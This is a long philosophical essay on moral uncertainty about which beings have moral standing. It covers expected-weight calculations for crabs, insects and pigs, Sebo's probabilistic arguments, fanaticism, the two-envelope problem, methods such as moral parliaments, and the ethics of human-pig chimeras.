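Karl thinks the crab very probably has no standing, while Goodpaster's follower thinks it very probably has some. They still give it almost the same expected weight, because life adds so little when its weight is 0.001. They could therefore disagree about whether the crab matters and agree about how much trouble to take to spare it.

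That agreement depends on the weight. Some people who think life is the criterion hold that all living things have equal standing, which would make the weight 1 and raise the follower's figure to about 0.7. Even if Nora gave their view a credence of only 0.01, it would add 0.01 to the crab's expected weight, a third of what sentience contributes. It would add the same amount to the expected weight of each bacterium on her hands, so she might hesitate to kill them by washing.

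### Sebo's argument from probability

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, uses probabilities to reach a conclusion that doesn't require precise weights:

1. If there is a non-negligible chance that a being matters for its own sake, we should give it at least some consideration when our actions may affect it.
2. A vast number of beings, including insects, have a non-negligible chance of mattering.
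3. So we should give at least some consideration to a vast number of beings.

Sebo supports the first premise with two examples in *Moral Circle Explosion*. The first is moral: someone is 90 per cent confident in a theory that permits killing a person and 10 per cent confident in one that forbids it. It seems wrong to go ahead as if the first theory were certainly true. The second is factual: someone is 90 per cent confident in a theory of mind on which plants feel nothing and 10 per cent confident in one on which they are sentient. Sebo thinks this person should also take into account the theory on which plants are sentient. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he rejected both "Do they definitely matter?" and "Do they probably matter?" as the right standard.

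The premise is easy to satisfy. A gardener could do so by thinking about the aphids and then spraying them, because the premise doesn't imply that a being has standing or that its interests should prevail. Sebo also thinks we should give many animals much higher priority than we now do, but to show that, he would need some estimate of how likely they are to matter and how much.

He supports the second premise by considering kinds of beings in turn. Scientists now widely accept that all vertebrates are likely to be sentient, and humans farm more than a hundred billion of them a year. He thinks octopuses are probably sentient, since they can learn, plan and solve problems. He is very unsure about insects. Some mantids go on mating while their partner eats them, which suggests that they feel little, but flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants. He gives a low but non-zero chance of sentience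 to plants and to nematodes, microscopic worms with a few hundred neurons. He counts quintillions of beings that might have standing, and the host of an interview for the Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics centre, described his later book as asking for consideration of septillions.

Most of this evidence is about indicators of sentience. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), Sebo mentions a declaration he helped to organise in 2024, which attributes a realistic chance of consciousness to all vertebrates and many invertebrates. Someone who is sure that only rational agents matter could accept the whole declaration and still give a fly no consideration. Sebo replies that nobody should be that sure, because every generation has made serious moral mistakes, and has more often wrongly excluded beings than wrongly included them. The historical record is more mixed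 if we set aside changes in factual belief, but his argument requires only a small chance that the fly's feelings matter.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) combine uncertainty about the criterion with uncertainty about the facts by multiplying three probabilities: that sentience is sufficient for moral standing, that certain computations are sufficient for sentience, and that some AI systems will soon perform those computations. If each is 25 per cent and they are independent, the result is about 2 per cent. Long and colleagues think that 90, 50 and 50 per cent would also be reasonable, which gives 22.5 per cent. Greater confidence in the criterion multiplies the result by 3.6, almost as much as the increases in the other two figures combined, which multiply it by 4. They argue that even 2 per cent is too high to ignore, because it is more like the chance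 of another pandemic than the chance of an alien invasion.

### One in a thousand

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo counts a chance as non-negligible if it is roughly one in a thousand or higher, according to a review from WellBeing International, an animal welfare organisation. He defends taking such risks seriously by comparing them with drunk driving, which is ordinarily wrong even if the driver has only a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on the way home. Philosophers who think we may ignore very small risks have usually set the limit lower. The proposals Bradley Monton has collected mostly lie between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion.

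It can be wrong to risk harm even when there may be nobody to harm. A demolition crew who thought there was a one in a thousand chance that someone was asleep in a building would be wrong to blow it up without checking. So although the driver endangers people who certainly matter and a gardener who sprays a fly may be harming nobody, that difference alone doesn't make the gardener's risk acceptable. The comparison with the crew is weaker when the gardener is unsure which criterion of moral standing is right, because the crew know what they are looking for and why it would matter.

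The threshold excludes little when we apply it to the criteria as well as to the facts. Nora is certain that a bacterium is alive and gives the life criterion a credence of 0.15, so for her a bacterium has at least a 15 per cent chance of standing. To exclude it, she would have to be more than 99.9 per cent confident that Goodpaster was wrong, and few people who take disagreement seriously could be that confident. Sebo accepts much of this. He believes that only sentient beings have moral standing, but he would still give some consideration to living things that feel nothing, because he might be mistaken.

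Applying a threshold to each individual also fails to account for how small chances add up. Suppose a farmer is about to spray a million tiny animals, each with a one in two thousand chance of mattering, and the threshold permits him to ignore each one. If their chances are independent, about 500 of them probably matter, and he will kill those 500 without having considered them. If the animals are all of one kind, probably either all of them matter or none do, so he runs a one in two thousand risk of killing a million beings that matter. Sebo could avoid both results by applying the threshold to the whole group, or by having no threshold and giving every being weight in proportion to its chance of mattering. He discusses the second option in *Moral Circle Explosion* without committing to it.

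### Ten million ants

If small chances of moral standing count in proportion to their size, large populations can outweigh everything else. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹, or ten billion billion. Suppose Nora thinks that insects have a one in ten chance of being sentient, and that an insect counts for a millionth of a human if sentience is the criterion. Given her 0.6 probability that sentience is the criterion, an insect's expected weight from sentience is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.00000006. All the insects together would then weigh as much as 600 billion humans, about 75 times the number now alive.

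This leaves out the chance that life is the criterion. If an insect's weight under that criterion were the same as the crab's, 0.001, Nora would have to add 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.00015 to each insect's expected weight, 2,500 times what sentience contributes. The same weight made almost no difference to the crab's total, but it accounts for nearly all of the insect's. Goodpaster could reasonably say that the weight should be far smaller for an insect, but Nora would need to know whether he meant ten times smaller or a billion times smaller.

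Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a related problem about the views that *The Moral Circle* treats as having some chance of being correct. Four of these views are that insects have moral standing, that every being with moral standing has an equal stake in life, that the value of different lives adds up, and that equal interests count equally whatever the species. Together, they seem to imply that one should save two ants from a runaway trolley rather than one human stranger.

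As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note, each view can have a serious chance of being true even if their combination does not. If Nora gave each a credence of 0.2 and treated them as independent, her credence in all four would be 0.0016. If she gave the ants no weight unless all four were true, two ants would have an expected weight of 0.0032, and she should save the stranger. But a colony of ten million ants would have an expected weight of 16,000, and she should let the stranger die.

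Sebo doesn't discuss that choice in the book, but he tries to keep his practical advice moderate. He says we may give some priority to those we are close to or can best help, that people have to look after themselves in order to look after others, and that many policies, such as ending factory farming, would benefit both humans and animals. He also thinks he may often neglect the risk that the microbes on his body matter. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say the basis for this last exemption is unclear. They suspect that his principles call for much greater sacrifices than he recommends, but they don't say whether we should accept those sacrifices or reject the principles.

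Multiplying credences by weights gives sensible guidance when stunning a crab would take a cook only a minute. It gives much less guidance when the answer depends on whether an ant's weight is a millionth or a billionth, because nobody has good evidence for either figure. Sebo's more modest conclusion that ants deserve some consideration is unaffected, because it holds for any weight above zero.

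### Whether moral uncertainty matters for action

All these calculations assume that Nora's doubts about the criteria affect what she ought to do. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny this. They agree that uncertainty about *facts* matters. If sentience is the true criterion, an even chance that the crab feels pain is a reason to stun it. But they think that what counts as a reason depends on the moral truth, not on anyone's confidence in it. On their view, Nora should use the probability of standing that the true criterion gives the crab, rather than 0.45. That probability is 0.5 if the criterion is sentience, 0 if it is rational agency, and 1 if it is life.

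In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), Harman argues from the way we blame people. One of her examples is a Mafia member who sincerely believes that loyalty to his "family" obliges him to kill innocent people. We rightly blame him for the killings, but if what he ought to do depended on his moral beliefs, he would be acting as he should, and it would be hard to see why we should blame him.

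Defenders of expected moral value can reply that they are describing which choice is reasonable given a person's credences, and that a choice can be reasonable in this sense but still wrong. They can also require the credences to be reasonable. Sepúlveda's view of the Indians would fail that test, since hardly any evidence could have changed it. The requirement helps less with a man raised in a slave-owning society where every teacher he trusted defended slavery, because his credences may fit the testimony he has heard. Harman would still blame him for keeping slaves. Her opponents can agree, but then they have to accept that we may blame someone for a choice that was reasonable given his beliefs.

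Weatherson, in *Normative Externalism* (2019), objects to the motive that the approach seems to require. He draws on Michael Smith's idea that good people care about things like honesty and their friends' welfare, not only about doing whatever is right. A cook might be sure that crabs feel pain but doubt that the pain of a creature without reason matters. If he stuns a crab to reduce his chance of doing wrong, he seems more concerned about his own moral record than about the crab.

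That may be true of some cooks, but a person can be unsure whether a being matters and still be concerned for it. A slave owner who began to suspect that slavery was wrong might have freed his slaves before he was fully convinced, because he couldn't bear the thought that he might be wronging them. We would think better of him than of an owner with the same doubts who waited for a conclusive argument.

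Nora also objects, on practical grounds, that she can't use the advice to follow whichever criterion is true, because she doesn't know which one that is. Weatherson responds that no theory can guide people through every doubt. Nora might also doubt that she should maximise expected moral value, and she would then need a further rule for that doubt, and perhaps another after it. He asks why the true criterion can't bind her even when she doubts it, if the rule about expected value can.

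This shows that the approach can't help everyone, but it may still help Nora. She is torn between criteria, but she doesn't seriously doubt that a greater risk of a worse wrong should count for more. Her credences are irrelevant to which act is right, as Harman and Weatherson say, but she has to use them to decide what it makes sense to do while she is unsure, since she has nothing else to go on.

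Much of Sebo's argument survives even if Harman and Weatherson are correct. In *Moral Circle Explosion* he assumes for most of the discussion that sentience is sufficient for moral standing. If that is true, uncertainty about whether insects feel anything is uncertainty about facts, and even Weatherson would count it. Harman and Weatherson would reject giving a tree consideration just because Goodpaster might be right. On their view, if he is wrong and the tree feels nothing, Nora has no reason to spare it for its own sake, however unsure she is.

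### When moral issues interact

People who accept the approach can still misapply it by considering one moral question at a time. A common example is the argument that anyone in doubt should eat vegetables rather than meat, because eating meat may be seriously wrong and eating vegetables is certainly permissible. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019), MacAskill warns that such arguments are too simple because moral issues interact, so a conclusion that looks secure on one issue can reverse when we consider another.

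For example, a woman buys beef from a farm where the cattle have good lives. She has a credence of 0.5 that killing a cow for food is wrong and gives that wrong a value of −10, so the expected value of killing the cow is −5 and she decides to stop buying beef. But the farmer breeds cattle only because people buy them. If she also has a credence of 0.3 that it is good to bring a happy animal into existence, and gives that good a value of 20, she must add 6. The total is now +1, so by the same method she should go on buying beef. For a factory-farmed pig whose life is miserable, creating the animal counts against buying the meat. If creating such a life has a value of −20, and she has the same credence that creating lives matters, the total is −11.

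Uncertainty about standing creates similar problems. Nora might give up eating crabs because each has an expected weight of 0.03. But if farmers killed an extra 2,000 insects to grow the food that replaced each crab, and each insect had an expected weight of 0.00003, the insects would together count for 0.06, twice as much as the crab. She can't avoid this by getting better evidence about crabs alone, because an experiment that convinced her that crabs feel pain might also make her think insects are more likely to feel it. Both weights would then rise, and she would have to estimate how much each had risen before she could tell whether to go back to eating crabs.

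## Comparing moral weight across rival criteria

Nora's calculations gave a human a weight of 1 whichever criterion was correct. This affects how much each criterion counts against the others, so it is not just a choice of unit, and a different choice can reverse what she should do.

### Stakes without a shared unit

Suppose a utilitarian gives relieving one person's toothache a value of 10 and relieving another's migraine a value of 30. If she multiplied all her numbers by a thousand, she would still make the same choices, because only the proportions between the numbers matter. But someone who averages across two theories has to add numbers from one to numbers from the other. Multiplying one theory's numbers by a thousand then has the same effect as multiplying the odds in its favour by a thousand.

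A Kantian can say that breaking a promise to a friend is less serious than enslaving him, and a utilitarian can say that an hour of toothache is less bad than a week of it. Neither can say how serious the broken promise is on the Kantian theory compared with the toothache on the utilitarian one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the problem to exchanging currencies. Converting dollars to yen requires an exchange rate, though not a world currency, and any exchange rate between two moral theories seems arbitrary.

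Even theories that agree about which beings matter may lack a common unit. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. To use simpler numbers than the book's, suppose that the utilitarian counts well-being itself and the prioritarian counts its square root. Raising someone's well-being from 0 to 4 is worth 4 on the first view and 2 on the second, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal 2 utilitarian units. But raising it from 64 to 81 is worth 17 on the first view and 1 on the second, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal 17 utilitarian units.

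MacAskill and his co-authors still think some theories are comparable, because they may attribute different amounts of the same underlying quantity, much as two people can disagree about a length. Even if that is right, Nora would still have to find the exchange rate.

### One man and four pigs

Nora can spare either one man or four pigs an hour of severe pain. She has a credence of 0.5 in the *parity view*, on which a pig's suffering counts as much as a human's, and 0.5 in the *hundredth view*, on which it counts one hundredth as much.

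If she sets the value of helping the man at 1, helping the four pigs is worth 4 on the parity view and 0.04 on the hundredth view. The average is (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 2.02, so she should help the pigs. If she instead sets the value of helping each pig at 1, helping all four is worth 4 on both views, while helping the man is worth 1 on the parity view and 100 on the hundredth view. The average for helping the man is 50.5, so she should help him.

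Philosophers call this the two-envelope problem, after a puzzle about money. You pick one of two envelopes, knowing that one contains twice as much as the other. The one you didn't pick seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, which makes it worth 1.25 times yours on average, so you should swap. But after you swap, the same reasoning implies that you should swap back.

| Scale | Man, parity view | Four pigs, parity view | Man, hundredth view | Four pigs, hundredth view |
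|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man fixed at 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Each pig fixed at 1 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 4 |

The parity view's numbers are the same in both rows, but the hundredth view's are a hundred times larger in the second. Someone certain of the hundredth view would make the same choice with either row. Nora is averaging, so the larger numbers give the hundredth view a hundred times the influence.

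If we multiply the hundredth view's numbers in the first row by k, the pigs' average exceeds the man's by (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 0.96k). The difference is zero when k is 3.125. Nora should help the pigs if k is smaller and the man if it is larger, but neither view determines k.

### Whether to fix the human

Brian Tomasik, a writer on animal suffering, argues in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering) that the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we measured pleasure by the firing of certain neurons, and knew that a human's pleasure was 1 and that two elephants' combined pleasure was equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The elephants' average would be 1.25, so we would gain 0.25 on average by choosing them over the human and lose 0.25 by switching back, and there would be no paradox.

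If Nora is unsure only how much pain pigs feel, she can measure the pain on one scale. But Tomasik thinks that if she knows what they feel and is unsure how much it matters, any average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. He therefore advises against averaging moral weights when the uncertainty is moral.

The choice of scale can affect where a lot of money goes. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* quotes a 2016 estimate by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky that campaigns to free hens from cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best charities helping people, if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's. If we fix the human's value, a credence of only 10 per cent that a hen counts for one hundredth of a human still makes the campaigns ten times as good in expectation. If we instead fix the hen's value, a credence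 of 10 per cent that a human counts for an astronomical number of hens favours giving all the money to the charities helping people.

Writing for Open Philanthropy in 2018, Karnofsky said he found it more intuitive to hold a human's moral weight fixed. People who give animals moral weight seem to think more is at stake in the world than people who don't. But he saw no clear principle for choosing between the two methods, and he thought this was a reason for caution.

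The essay *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues that we should hold the human value constant and treat the chicken's as the unknown. We know from our own experience how bad human pain is, and we understand a chicken's pain only by comparing it with ours. Discovering that people have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion would not make a toothache matter less. The chicken's value would also make a poor unit because it might be zero, and we cannot divide by zero.

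This is a good argument if the parity and hundredth views are rival theories of how much pigs feel. It is less persuasive if Nora wonders whether rational agency gives a man's pain an importance beyond how it feels, because feeling the pain won't answer that question. The essay acknowledges that the same paradox can arise within a single human life, since a frustrated desire might matter half or twice as much as an unpleasant feeling. It also leaves open whether philosophers such as Regan extend Kant's reasons to animals or give different ones.

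Which value to fix seems to depend on why someone accepts the hundredth view. One person may agree with the parity view about the man but think it exaggerates the importance of pigs. Another may agree with it about pigs but think it misses a special dignity in people. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel reason somewhat like the second person. They think utilitarianism implies that humans have no rights, and they object that humans without rights would lack a certain kind of value.

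Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* proposes looking for groups of theories that share enough principles to support comparisons. Both versions of the hundredth view share something with the parity view, the first its valuation of the man and the second its valuation of the pigs. If Nora divided her 0.5 credence equally between the two versions, the man's value would average 25.75 and the pigs' 3.01. A credence of just over 1 per cent in the dignity version would be enough to make her help the man.

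### Fanaticism

If the stakes are higher, an even smaller credence can determine the choice. Suppose Nora fixes the man at 1 on both of her original views but adds a third, with a credence of one in a million. It agrees with the parity view about pigs, but makes a person's pain ten million times as important as the parity view does. This adds 10 to the man's average, bringing it to about 11, compared with about 2 for the pigs. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false determines their choice because so much would be at stake if it were true.

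MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is correct, but has a tiny credence in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely bad on that view, any positive credence in it makes the expected value of lying infinitely bad. But Doug should also have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong not to save the ten people. With infinities on both sides, the expected value of each option is undefined.

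One response is to give such theories no credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject this because a person with zero credence in absolutism could never come to believe it, even if everyone they respected accepted it after long reflection. They also point out, correctly, that infinite stakes cause trouble when people are uncertain about ordinary facts, since someone might think there is a minute chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. But knowing that the problem also arises there doesn't help Doug decide.

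They also suggest considering more than one exchange rate. If the absolutist and the utilitarian agree about the value of saving a life, the absolutist thinks lying is infinitely worse than the utilitarian does. If they instead agree about how bad lying is, the utilitarian thinks saving a life is infinitely more important than the absolutist does. Doug can divide his credence between these two scales, and he may then lie if the second scale has at least a ninety-ninth of the credence he gives absolutism.

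Nora could similarly allow for a scale on which the parity view and her third view give helping the man the same value. On the parity view, helping him would then be worth ten million and helping the pigs forty million, a difference of thirty million in the pigs' favor. On the third view, helping the man is worth only about ten million more than helping the pigs. She should therefore help the pigs if she thinks the parity view on this scale is more than about a third as likely as the third view. Both probabilities are tiny, however, and it is hard to see how she could compare them.

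### What the other methods recommend

Other methods either avoid comparing stakes across theories or use a rule to set the comparison. The table shows what Nora should do under each method when she is evenly divided and when her credence in the parity view is 0.6.

| Method | Evenly divided | 0.6 in the parity view |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, man fixed at 1 | Pigs | Pigs |
| Expected value, each pig fixed at 1 | Man | Man |
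| Following the most probable theory | Either | Pigs |
| Equal variance, two options | Either | Pigs |
| Equal variance, four options | Man | Pigs |
| Bargaining over this choice alone | Toss a coin | 60 per cent chance of helping the pigs |
| Dividing many such choices | Half for each | 60 per cent for the pigs |

### Following the most probable theory

The simplest method is to act on whichever theory one thinks most likely to be true, as people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians often seem to do. This needs no exchange rate, but it rules out hedging. Suppose Nora could give everyone a weaker drug that removes three quarters of the pain. On the parity view, this is worth 3.75, while helping only the pigs is worth 4. On the hundredth view, it is worth 0.78, while helping only the man is worth 1. The drug is therefore nearly the best option on one view and fairly good on the other,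 but the method would oblige Nora to refuse it if she had a credence of 0.51 in either view.

The method also depends on how we count theories. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.4 in the parity view and 0.2 in each of three others, on which a pig counts for 1/50, 1/100 or 1/200 of a human. The parity view is the most probable, so under this method she should help the pigs, even though she is 60 per cent confident that she should help the man. A 2022 paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, discusses a variant that avoids this result by choosing the *act* most likely to be right. Under that variant she should help the man, but she still couldn't choose the weaker drug.

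Gustafsson, who once defended following the most probable theory, now rejects it for another reason. Suppose Nora is evenly divided between two views and is about to read an article that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. She will then have to choose between the best project on that view, which is worth 5 on that view and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both.

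If she follows the most probable theory, she will choose the project favoured by whichever view the article supports. If the parity view is true, the article has a 60 per cent chance of supporting it, so the expected value of her plan is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4. The expected value is the same if the hundredth view is true. Always choosing the compromise is worth 4 on both views, so she can tell before reading the article that her plan is worse whichever view is correct. Gustafsson argues that a similar problem affects other methods that avoid comparing theories, including the next one.

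### Giving theories an equal spread

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that classify every act as either permitted or forbidden. In their example, Sophie could lie to a murderer to save her family. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst outcome is forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and 1 per cent credence in absolutism, which forbids the lie. If she equalises the two theories' extremes over all possible decisions, she must not lie, because the lie is then as bad under absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism.

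They prefer to equalise the theories' *variance*, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. This reflects how widely a theory spaces all the options, not just the two extremes. They recommend it only when there is no fact about how the theories compare, and they defend it as giving each theory an "equal say" in proportion to its credence.

If Nora considers only her two options, equalising the variance makes the difference between them the same size on both views, so the options tie if she divides her credence evenly. Adding the options of helping everyone and helping nobody breaks the tie. On the parity view, helping everyone is worth 5, helping the pigs 4, helping the man 1 and helping nobody 0. On the hundredth view, the values are 1.04, 0.04, 1 and 0. To equalise the variances, we divide each view's values by their standard deviation (the square root of the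 variance), which is about 2.06 on the parity view and 0.5 on the hundredth view. Helping the pigs is then better by 1.46 on the parity view, and helping the man is better by 1.92 on the hundredth view, so with evenly divided credence Nora should help the man.

Multiplying the hundredth view's original numbers by 100 makes no difference, because this also multiplies their standard deviation by 100. But the answer depends on which options we include, and MacAskill and colleagues favour including all possible decisions. If those include decisions about billions of farmed pigs, the values on the parity view will be spread so widely that the view has very little influence over what happens to these four. A theory on which more beings matter may therefore have less influence over decisions about each of them.

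Tomasik raises a similar worry about equalising the best and worst outcomes across moral views. Someone unsure whether only their own welfare matters or the welfare of all animals does would probably have to act selfishly, because improving one's own life by a tenth of its possible range is much easier than doing the same for the whole animal kingdom. Tomasik doesn't accept this conclusion, and few people who are unsure about animals would.

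### A parliament of theories

In a *moral parliament*, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Tomasik prefers this to averaging moral weights. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt studied a version based on a standard solution to bargaining problems. When the delegations are equal in size, this version picks the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement.

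Suppose each side would get its worst outcome without an agreement, and Nora helps the pigs with probability p. The parity delegates then gain 3p and the hundredth delegates gain 0.96(1 − p). The product of these gains is largest when p is 0.5, so she should toss a coin. Multiplying the hundredth view's numbers by 100 makes the product 100 times larger for every p, so it is still largest at 0.5 and the two-envelope reversal disappears. Nora's third view has little influence because only one delegate in a million represents it.

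The delegates can often do better than a coin toss when they have several choices to make. Suppose Nora must choose tomorrow between one man and 90 pigs. Helping the pigs is better by 89 on the parity view, while helping the man is better by only 0.1 on the hundredth view. The delegates could agree to help the man today and the pigs tomorrow, which both sides would prefer to tossing a coin each time.

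Since the bargaining is imaginary, there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, including a lottery to choose which theory decides. The Happier Lives Institute paper shows that the lottery version can favour theories that are less averse to risk. In its example, a theory with 60 per cent of the credence gets only half of the money, because its delegates would accept less to avoid the risk of getting nothing. It is hard to see why a theory's attitude to risk should affect its influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected value.

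### Dividing the resources

The Happier Lives Institute paper proposes giving each theory a share of the resources in proportion to one's credence in it. Someone who has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations would divide her donations 60 to 40. By contrast, maximising expected value usually sends all the money to one cause. Under the paper's proposal, if Nora had a hundred doses, each enough for either one man or four pigs, and was evenly divided between a theory that favours the men and one that favours the pigs, she would spare 50 men and 200 pigs. If she had only one dose, she would hold a lottery.

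The imagined owners of the shares may also make contracts with each other. If the weaker drug were available and one dose could treat a man and four pigs together, both sides would gain by buying only that drug. A hundred doses of it would be worth 375 on the parity view and 78 on the hundredth view, compared with 250 and 52 if they divided the stronger drug.

We don't usually divide resources this way when we are uncertain about facts. A doctor who thought one treatment had a 60 per cent chance of curing a disease and another had a 40 per cent chance would not give the second to 40 per cent of her patients, unless she wanted to run an experiment. The paper replies that moral uncertainty is different and that, on reflection, dividing the money seems much more reasonable there. This reply will be more convincing to people who feel pulled between two moral views than to people who think they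 are trying to find out which view is true.

Karnofsky also favoured dividing Open Philanthropy's money into "buckets" for different worldviews, although he called an equal split blunt and unprincipled. One reason was to avoid missing rare opportunities. He imagined that, after weighting, campaigns for hens did as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life, while ordinary charities for people improved only one year for every $500. If a new medical treatment improved two years per dollar, maximising expected value would still mean giving all the money to the hen campaigns. Karnofsky thought one should fund the treatment, because it did a thousand times as much good per dollar as ordinary charities for people.

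He also wanted to give more money to worldviews on which more was at stake, and to honour bargains their supporters might have made before anyone knew which causes would offer the best opportunities. The first adjustment requires some comparison of stakes between worldviews, which the division was meant to avoid.

### Rethink Priorities' estimates

People comparing projects often want numbers. In *Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty*, Bruns and Davies ran a simulation that sampled scholars' views about six animals, from crickets to elephants. The scholars disagreed about how much the animals could suffer and how much that suffering mattered, so averaging their views would require a scale for the moral disagreement as well as the factual one.

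In 2023, a team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, published estimates that avoided much of the moral disagreement. The team assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts count equally whichever species feels them. It then estimated each animal's *welfare range*, the difference between the best and worst it can feel at a time, as a fraction of a human's. Adjusted for the chance that the animal isn't sentient, the median estimates were about 0.52 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens and 0.02 for crabs. For chickens, the 5th and 95th percentiles were roughly 0.002 and 0.87.

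On the middle estimate, if the four pigs and the man were all in the worst pain they could feel, helping the pigs would be worth 2.06 times as much as helping the man. This is close to Nora's 2.02, but only by coincidence.

The team combined several models of what determines a welfare range, and set the human at 1 in each of them. Suppose a pig's welfare range is 0.5 in one model and 0.01 in another. The pig's average is then 0.255. If the pig is set at 1 instead, the human's average is 51, so a pig is worth about 0.02 of a human. Someone who thinks we know human pain directly will prefer 0.255. But if one model implies that larger brains produce much more intense experience than we supposed, it is less obvious that the human value should stay at 1.

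The middle estimates are medians, which stay consistent whichever species is used as the unit. If the median estimate of a pig's moral weight is 0.52 times a human's, the median estimate of a human's is about 1.9 times a pig's. But a median doesn't reflect how extreme the less likely values are, so it can't replace the average in an expected-value calculation.

Karl could accept all of these estimates and still not know how much a pig counts. He thinks rational agency is probably the criterion, and on that view a pig's welfare range doesn't affect whether it has moral standing.

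## Precaution and the cost of including too much or too little

Precaution about moral standing has to take account of two possible errors. *Wrongful exclusion* is treating a being that has moral standing as if it had none, and *wrongful inclusion* is treating something that has none as if it had some. Suppose sentience is the criterion. If snails can suffer, a gardener who kills them with salt wrongly excludes them. If they feel nothing, his neighbour, who spends an hour every evening carrying snails from her garden to a hedge, wrongly includes them and loses time she could have spent with her sick father.

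People can also misjudge how much moral status a being has. Danaher, in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, points out that giving mice slightly more status than they deserve might require only a little extra care. Giving them nearly the status of humans would require us to end pest control, and if they didn't deserve that status, we would have wasted a great deal of effort.

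### Pigs with human organs

*Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* (Koplin and Wilkinson, 2019) discusses a possible source of organs for transplant. Scientists would disable the genes that a pig embryo needs to grow a kidney, inject human stem cells, and let a sow carry the embryo. If it worked, the human cells would grow into a human kidney. The animal would be a chimera, with cells from more than one embryo. Some of its human cells might end up in its brain, and many people worry that it would then think somewhat as humans do.

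Koplin and Wilkinson call the moral status of such an animal "doubly uncertain" because we wouldn't know which mental abilities it had, and we don't know which ones confer full moral status. Sandin's *Commentary on Koplin and Wilkinson* (2019) draws the same distinction.

A common proposal is to keep human cells out of the brains of human-pig chimeras. We could then expect a chimera to have an ordinary pig's mind, which would reduce the doubt about its abilities. But we still wouldn't know whether an ordinary pig's mind is enough for full moral status, and that doubt applies to every farmed pig too.

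The abilities of ordinary pigs are also in doubt. In one experiment, a small pig knew where to find food and a larger pig didn't. The larger pig learned to follow the smaller one and push it aside. The smaller pig then began to wait until the larger one was far away, out of sight or busy before going to the food. Each pig may have understood what the other knew, or may only have learned which habits got it fed.

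Koplin and Wilkinson conclude that it is inconsistent to worry about farming chimeras but not about farming pigs. A chimera may be more likely to have full moral status, but its kidney could save someone's life, whereas bacon only gives people the pleasure of eating it. One could avoid the inconsistency by saying that being partly human is what matters, but this would imply that we should also worry about a pig with a human pancreas and an ordinary pig's brain, and few people think we should.

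*Harming animals for research and for food in conditions of moral uncertainty* (2019) separates two claims in Koplin and Wilkinson's argument. The sociological claim is that many people object to farming chimeras for organs but not to farming pigs for food. The ethical claim is that if uncertainty gives us strong reasons against the first practice, it gives us similar reasons against the second. The ethical claim could be true even if hardly anyone held the pair of attitudes that Koplin and Wilkinson criticise.

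To consider how sure we should be that chimeras lack full moral status before we kill them for their kidneys, Koplin and Wilkinson imagine a clinic that normally uses pigs with no human brain cells. In a small percentage of cases the pig's organ fails to grow, and the clinic uses a newborn human baby instead. Most people would allow this only if the percentage were extremely low, and some would insist on zero. The comparison isn't exact, because a clinic with enough patients would be practically certain to kill some babies, whereas chimeras of the same kind probably either all have full moral status or all lack it. This difference matters to someone who thinks it is especially bad to adopt a policy that is certain to kill babies, but not to someone who cares only about the expected number of victims.

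### Three rules and a snail

In *How should we treat human–pig chimeras, non-chimeric pigs and other beings* (2019), a reply to commentators, Koplin and Wilkinson ask how we should treat any being of uncertain moral status. Sebo's *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018) compares three rules for when we are unsure whether a being is sentient. The *incautionary principle* permits us to treat the being as non-sentient. The *precautionary principle* requires us to treat it as sentient. The *expected value principle* requires us to weight its moral value by the chance that it is sentient, as Nora did with the crab.

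If the gardener thinks there is a one in ten chance that snails can suffer, the incautionary principle still permits him to pour salt on them for fun, even if he could just as easily leave them alone. That is hard to accept when he thinks there is a real chance he is causing agony. The principle also needs a threshold for how much doubt is enough to disregard a being's possible suffering, because he can't strictly prove that his neighbour feels pain either.

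*The Edge of the Moral Circle* (Sebo 2024) describes a thought experiment that counts against exclusion. You are born into a future in which digital minds hold power, and they are unsure whether biological minds like yours matter. You would not want them to assume that you don't. But you enter the experiment already knowing that you matter, so you learn little from it about the harm of including things that don't. If the digital minds could rescue either you or a robot vacuum cleaner, you might not want them to resolve every doubt in the vacuum cleaner's favor.

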